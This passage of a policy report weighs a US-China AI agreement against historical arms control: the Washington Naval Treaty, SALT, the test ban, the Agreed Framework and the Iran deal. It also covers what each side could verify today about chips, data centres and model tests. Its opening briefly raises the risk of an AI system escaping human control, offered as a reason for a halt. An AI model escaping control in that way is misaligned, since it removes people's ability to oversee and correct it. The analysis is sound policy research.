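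Supporters of a halt believe that the world might not recover from the first serious failure. If so, small steps do not limit the loss, and a hotline is no help once a system has escaped human control. The main objection is that a halt requires a full agreement, which uncooperative rivals refuse. It would also increase the temptation to cheat, since a state that secretly continued while everyone else stopped could gain an enormous advantage. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

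### What each side could check today

The R Street Institute supports talks, crisis lines and voluntary norms with China but opposes any binding agreement. One example it cites is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. When Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the other parties had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But the withdrawal was public and took two years to come into effect, which gave them time to respond. The institute's other example, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a better warning for AI because nobody outside saw the breach.

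R Street also argues that AI has no measure comparable to a warship's tonnage, which outsiders could estimate and which roughly matched the ship's power. Computing power is the nearest equivalent, but it is a poor guide to what AI systems can do. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China but leads by only about six months.

Governments could still check some things without any new technology.

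| Subject | What the other side could check now | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales and data centres' customer records | Smuggled chips and false customers |
| Data centres | Their location, size and approximate power supply | What the chips inside are doing |
| Test results | Models that anyone can download | Models that a company keeps private |
| Incident reports | Whether a report matches the victim's own records | Accidents with no outside victim |

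The United States is already building part of a system for tracking chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. According to the National Law Review, exporters must also treat missing customer information as a warning sign. These rules are meant to deny China access to American AI, but an agreement would need similar records. China would have to supply records of the chips it makes, and it would be unlikely to do so while Washington used such information to tighten its controls.

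Enforcement has been uneven. The White House says that the developer of Kimi K3 trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. Rhodium reports that the Commerce Department delayed action for months against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and acted only after a scandal in November 2026.

Satellites can show a large data centre under construction and much of its cooling and power equipment, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. A ban on large data centres would therefore be fairly easy to check, but it would stop a lot of harmless work. Checking a ban on large training runs would require someone to look inside the data centres.

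The United States can check test results for Chinese models more easily than China can check those for American ones. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need Beijing's permission or have to rely on the developer's own results. The leading American companies do not let anyone download their best models, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model. If both countries promised to test models before release, Washington could check many of the Chinese results itself, but Beijing would have to trust American reports. Outside audits would help, and Illinois will require them for frontier AI from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

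Incident reports are easiest to check when the accident harms someone in the other country, because the victim has their own records. A company could hide an accident inside its own laboratory from both its government and foreigners. Whistleblower protection might expose some of these accidents, but it would work less well where employees fear the state.

More thorough checks would need equipment that does not yet exist in a form both sides could trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and staff interviews or whistleblower programmes. It concludes that governments could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. But engineers have yet to build or properly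 test much of the technology, and the devices would have to reveal a forbidden training run without exposing company methods or government secrets.

Several kinds of promise would be hard to check even with these methods. A small team can improve an algorithm without using many chips, so a ban on certain research would be very hard to verify. Neither government could be sure that the other had published all its safety findings or that a company was not secretly using a private model to design the next one.

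Promises about military AI, such as the Lima statement, are no easier to check. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that at Lima the two governments negotiated when and how to announce their policy, not whether to follow it. Each thought human control of nuclear weapons was in its own interest. A government can rely on such a promise only while it believes the other still considers the promise in its own interest.

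## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases and adds two earlier agreements, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. It leaves out the American and Chinese promises on AI, which are too recent to judge.

| Agreement | What it limited | Means of checking | Where competition moved | How long it lasted | Who ended it | Next step |
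|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and other large warships | Spies and press reports | Cruisers | Until the end of 1936 | Japan | London treaty, 1930 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Visits by other parties' observers | No known shift | In force since 1961 | Nobody | Environmental protocol, 1991 |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Test messages | Not applicable | In use since 1963 | Nobody | Modernisation, 1971 |
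| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Sensors outside the country | Underground tests | In force since 1963 | Nobody | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads | Five years, then informally | Expired | SALT II, 1979 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | No clear shift | 30 years | United States | Protocol, 1974 |
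| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres | Captains' own reports | No clear shift | In force since 1972 | Nobody | Protocol, 1973 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | None | A secret Soviet programme | In force since 1975 | Nobody, though Moscow broke it | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
| Chinese export pledges, 1992–2004 | Missile and nuclear exports | Foreign intelligence | Missile parts | Partly kept | Nobody | Published export rules, 1997 and 2002 |
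| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korean plutonium | IAEA inspectors | Uranium enrichment | Eight years | United States and North Korea | None that lasted |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment | IAEA inspectors | Missiles, which it left out | Just over two years with the United States | United States | None |

Every agreement in the table that capped numbers or froze production has ended. The agreements still in force ban an activity, set rules of conduct or open a line of communication. A cap reflects the balance of strength when the parties sign it, and that balance changes. A ban on atmospheric tests needs no revision when one side builds more missiles. But an agreement can last a long time without working, as the biological weapons ban has.

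Of the five agreements that ended, only the Agreed Framework collapsed over an accusation of secret cheating, the danger critics of arms control usually warn about. The ABM Treaty, the Iran deal and the naval treaty ended because a government no longer wanted them.

### The naval treaty of 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. With some exceptions, it stopped the construction of battleships for ten years. It also capped the total tonnage of large warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, including many unfinished ones. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build them until the London treaty of 1930 capped the American, British and Japanese totals.

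All the major parties stretched the rules. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons, although their limit was 33,000. The United States claimed that a clause on protection against air and submarine attack allowed the extra weight. Japan's cruiser Atago and Italy's Gorizia were each 20 per cent heavier than announced. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom the paper cites, thinks the United States missed most of the Japanese violations.

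Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement without Japan in 1936. It let them build larger ships if outsiders did, and in 1938 they raised their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. By then Japan had begun building the Yamato, which turned out to be 95 per cent heavier than announced. The ship broke no limit, because Japan started it after the treaty had lapsed, although Downs and colleagues list it among the treaty's compliance problems. It still counts against the British Admiralty's 1932 advice, reported by Coe and Vaynman, that any "large excess would be readily detected", because foreigners could tell that Japan was building a battleship but not how big it was.

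The R Street Institute is partly right that the treaty favoured the country that was willing to leave it. The treaty stopped the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which made Japan safer in the western Pacific. But the treaty wasn't responsible for the shortfall in American ships, because the United States chose to build fewer than the treaty allowed until 1934, when Congress authorised construction up to the limits.

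### Whether agreements need a recent crisis

Rivals can reach agreements without first frightening each other. The hotline and the partial test ban both came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, nearly three years before that crisis. Their scientists had worked in Antarctica during an international research programme in 1957 and 1958. Seven of the countries claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped.

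The treaty set these claims aside without settling them. It reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes, banned nuclear explosions there and let the parties send observers to any station at any time. Meanwhile, Soviet negotiators in Geneva were resisting inspections of suspected nuclear tests. Coe and Vaynman take the Antarctic inspections as evidence that Moscow did not object to inspection in principle. Observers in Antarctica would not be on Soviet territory and would see few military secrets.

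SALT I and the biological weapons ban did not follow a recent crisis either. Crises can also do harm. The loss of an American spy plane in 1960 wrecked a summit, and the test moratorium ended in 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. A crisis seems to help most with an agreement about the danger it has just revealed. The hotline dealt with slow messages between leaders, and the Agreed Framework dealt with the reactors that had brought the United States close to bombing North Korea.

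### Whether the rivals must be equally strong

The United States was much stronger than China in the 1990s, and much stronger than North Korea and Iran when they signed their agreements. It was also well ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles in 1963. Rivals therefore do not have to be equally strong to reach an agreement, but how equal they are affects what kind of agreement they can make.

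The balance of strength matters most when both sides limit the same weapon. Moscow refused a freeze on missiles when it was far behind and accepted one when it had more launchers. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage in 1922, but came to resent the ratio and demanded equality before it left the treaty. When one side is much stronger, it usually offers something else in return, such as fuel oil, sanctions relief or satellite licences. These agreements depend on the stronger side's willingness to keep providing these benefits.

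Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to war. Equality might therefore also help because two leading powers may share an interest in keeping others from catching up. This fits the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it does little to explain the rules for ships at sea, which put no third country at a disadvantage.

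### Whether each side must be able to check from outside

Five of the agreements relied on what each side could observe without inspectors: the naval treaty, the test ban, SALT I, the ABM Treaty and Incidents at Sea. Their record of detecting violations is good but not perfect. Satellites found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk before it could operate, but spies and newspapers missed a lot of extra tonnage on Japanese ships. No violation on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme went undetected under these five agreements.

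Inspectors inside the country monitored North Korea's frozen reactor and Iran's declared enrichment plants, so being able to check an agreement from outside, such as by satellite, is not essential. It also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, since the United States could check compliance with the ABM Treaty by satellite and still withdrew. Easy checking mainly reduces the risk of a large secret breach. It can also tempt negotiators to limit what they can see instead of what matters most, as in SALT I, which limited missile launchers but not warheads.

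### Whether support must survive a change of government

This condition matches how agreements ended better than the other three do. The ABM Treaty, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal all ended under American presidents who had not signed them. Coe and Vaynman also attribute Japan's departure from the naval treaties to political change at home.

The condition is less useful for forecasting, because we usually infer that support was durable from the fact that the agreement lasted. A large majority in the legislature is not a reliable sign either. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the partial test ban by 80 to 19, yet only the test ban is still in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted new missile defences, whereas the test ban allowed underground testing, which met most American needs until 1992.

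Political change can also make agreements possible. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to sign when they are unsure of each other. A government that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat has little reason to negotiate. If the rival gets a new leader and that estimate falls closer to 50 per cent, an agreement may be worth the risk, provided it includes strict monitoring. In September 1987, three months before President Reagan signed the INF Treaty, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

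Vaynman's theory also covers states that have been cooperating informally. If one of them becomes less predictable, the other may want a written agreement with light monitoring as a hedge. Durable support therefore helps an agreement last, but states that wait for it before negotiating could miss the best opportunities.

### How rare arms control is

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven a decade, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Her definition includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so voluntary agreements between rivals are rarer. Coe and Vaynman note that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and they suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping are the reason.

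"Why Arms Control Is So Rare", by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, measures arming instead of agreements. They study the confrontation between the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, according to their analysis of a database of national military spending, adjusted for inflation. In each, they found cases where monitoring would have exposed too much to the other side. They infer that this problem explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. However, they chose very large rivalries, and the problem may be milder in smaller ones.

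We can't estimate the odds that talks will succeed from either figure without also counting the negotiations that failed and the rivals that never tried to negotiate.

### Whether rivals return cooperation

Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-way street*, studied how the United States, the Soviet Union and China behaved towards one another from 1948 to 1989. Each country acts towards two others, which gives six relationships to measure. Researchers doing this kind of work score reported events, such as a threat, a visit or a trade deal, by how friendly or hostile they are. They then test whether friendly acts by one government tend to be followed by friendly acts from the other, after allowing for each one's earlier behaviour.

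Goldstein and Freeman found that the three governments returned each other's cooperation, and that relations improved in a pattern they called "two steps forward, one step back". This supports the logic of Osgood's GRIT, but much of each government's behaviour was routine and continued whatever the others did. Later research found that the United States became much less likely to return Soviet concessions in the 1980s. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) uses the results to build a model of relations between the United States and China in which reciprocity is weaker than standard theories of cooperation assume.

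The evidence is encouraging for a government considering a first gesture. It is less informative about arms limits, because returning a friendly visit is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon.

### Whether good compliance proves anything

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law and politics, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment does little to explain why. They attributed most lapses to ambiguous texts, lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, practical help and more openness.

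Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think it may prove very little, because states may comply only when they have signed treaties that require little of them. They propose judging a treaty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

In their model, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent, which requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

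They apply the test to US arms agreements since 1945 and find few deep ones. SALT II allowed land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40 per cent, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. START I was much deeper, cutting missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. But the Soviet political system was changing so much that past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they cut tariffs more deeply over time. The old trade system had authorised sanctions only once, while the World Trade Organization made their approval almost automatic.

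The objection applies to several cases in the table. Neither superpower was planning major bases in Antarctica, and nobody gains much by cheating on a hotline agreement. The United States had already given up biological weapons before it signed the ban, and it had no plans to build the missile launchers that SALT I prohibited. The rules for ships at sea changed how captains behaved, but both navies benefited immediately from fewer collisions.

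In other cases, states gave up at least some things of value to them. North Korea shut down a working reactor and abandoned two larger ones, and Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The naval powers scrapped ships they had paid for. Both superpowers gave up atmospheric tests that their armed forces had found useful, and China stopped selling complete long-range missiles. In most of these cases, a state that broke the agreement also risked consequences such as sanctions, the loss of oil deliveries or the other side resuming tests.

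The biological weapons ban required a deep change in Soviet behaviour, because the Soviet Union was expanding its programme, and almost nothing enforced the ban. The Soviet Union violated it, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

Their test can undervalue a shallow agreement, though, because a treaty that only confirms what both sides are already doing may still restrain them later, when one of them wants to stop. The unwritten testing moratorium of 1958 lasted nearly three years before the Soviet Union ended it with a day's notice. The partial test ban requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and neither superpower has withdrawn.

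### Colin Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that hostile states need arms control but will not accept it, while friendly states would accept it but have no use for it. Dodge and Hochberg cite the book in their case against an AI agreement. Trachtenberg (2025) similarly argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to overturn the existing order.

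Some of the record supports Gray. The superpowers failed to ban multiple warheads when a ban would have mattered most, and cut their arsenals deeply only as the Cold War was ending. Japan left the naval treaties as it moved towards war. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons ban and ignored it.

The partial test ban is harder for Gray to explain. The superpowers signed it less than a year after they nearly went to war, and it ended atmospheric tests that both had been conducting on a huge scale. The North Korean freeze came months after Washington had considered air strikes, and it stopped a programme that could have produced dozens of bombs. A defender of Gray could reply that the signatories must have been less hostile than they seemed, but the theory becomes untestable if every successful agreement counts as proof that the rivals were friendly enough not to need it.

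The paradox also leaves out rivals who are unsure of each other, and Vaynman expects new agreements between such rivals. Governments with opposing aims can still reach a deal, because each can expect to gain from it for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between agreements meant to achieve disarmament, stability or an advantage over the rival, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty.

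Gray's argument is much stronger against limits on the weapons a government considers most important to its plans than against rules that reduce accidents or fallout. Hostile states need such rules more than friendly states do.

### Denial and agreements among willing states

Denial does not need the rival's consent, so it remains available when talks fail. On its own, it has mostly just delayed rivals. American secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing an atomic bomb in 1949, and Iran's enrichment programme grew despite sanctions. Denial has worked better when combined with diplomacy. China made several of its export pledges because the United States first imposed sanctions and then offered to lift them.

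Governments can also make rules with countries that are already willing. Seven industrial democracies wrote the 1987 missile export guidelines without China. This gave China rules to adopt when it wanted better relations, and its own list of controlled goods closely followed theirs 15 years later. The guidelines could not stop Chinese sales in the meantime, and Chinese companies still supply missile parts.

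A partial agreement works well when its members cause most of the problem, and badly when the main danger comes from a country outside it. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, but fallout still dropped because the countries that stopped had caused most of it. The 1936 naval treaty could not hold down the size of British and American battleships once Japan, which stayed outside it, was free to build larger ones.

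### Why the record cannot show what would have happened without talks

Comparing rivals that negotiated with rivals that did not is a poor way to judge engagement, because governments choose when to negotiate and tend to do so when they already see some chance of success. Failed talks are a poor comparison too, because whatever made them fail may also have made the rivalry more dangerous. With so few cases, one unusual leader can change the pattern. Gorbachev's rise alone affects the results for missiles, chemical weapons and the Krasnoyarsk radar.

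Comparing the activities an agreement restricted with those it didn't avoids some of these problems, because the governments and the period are the same. Under the test ban, SALT I and the Chinese missile pledges, the restricted activities stopped or slowed, while underground tests, warhead numbers and sales of missile parts, which were not restricted, continued or grew.

These differences suggest that limits can change what governments do, but the differences probably exaggerate the benefit. If an agreement shifts competition to activities it doesn't restrict, those activities grow faster than they would have without it, which makes the limits look more effective than they were. Some of the extra warheads and underground tests may have resulted from the limits themselves, though nobody can say how many.
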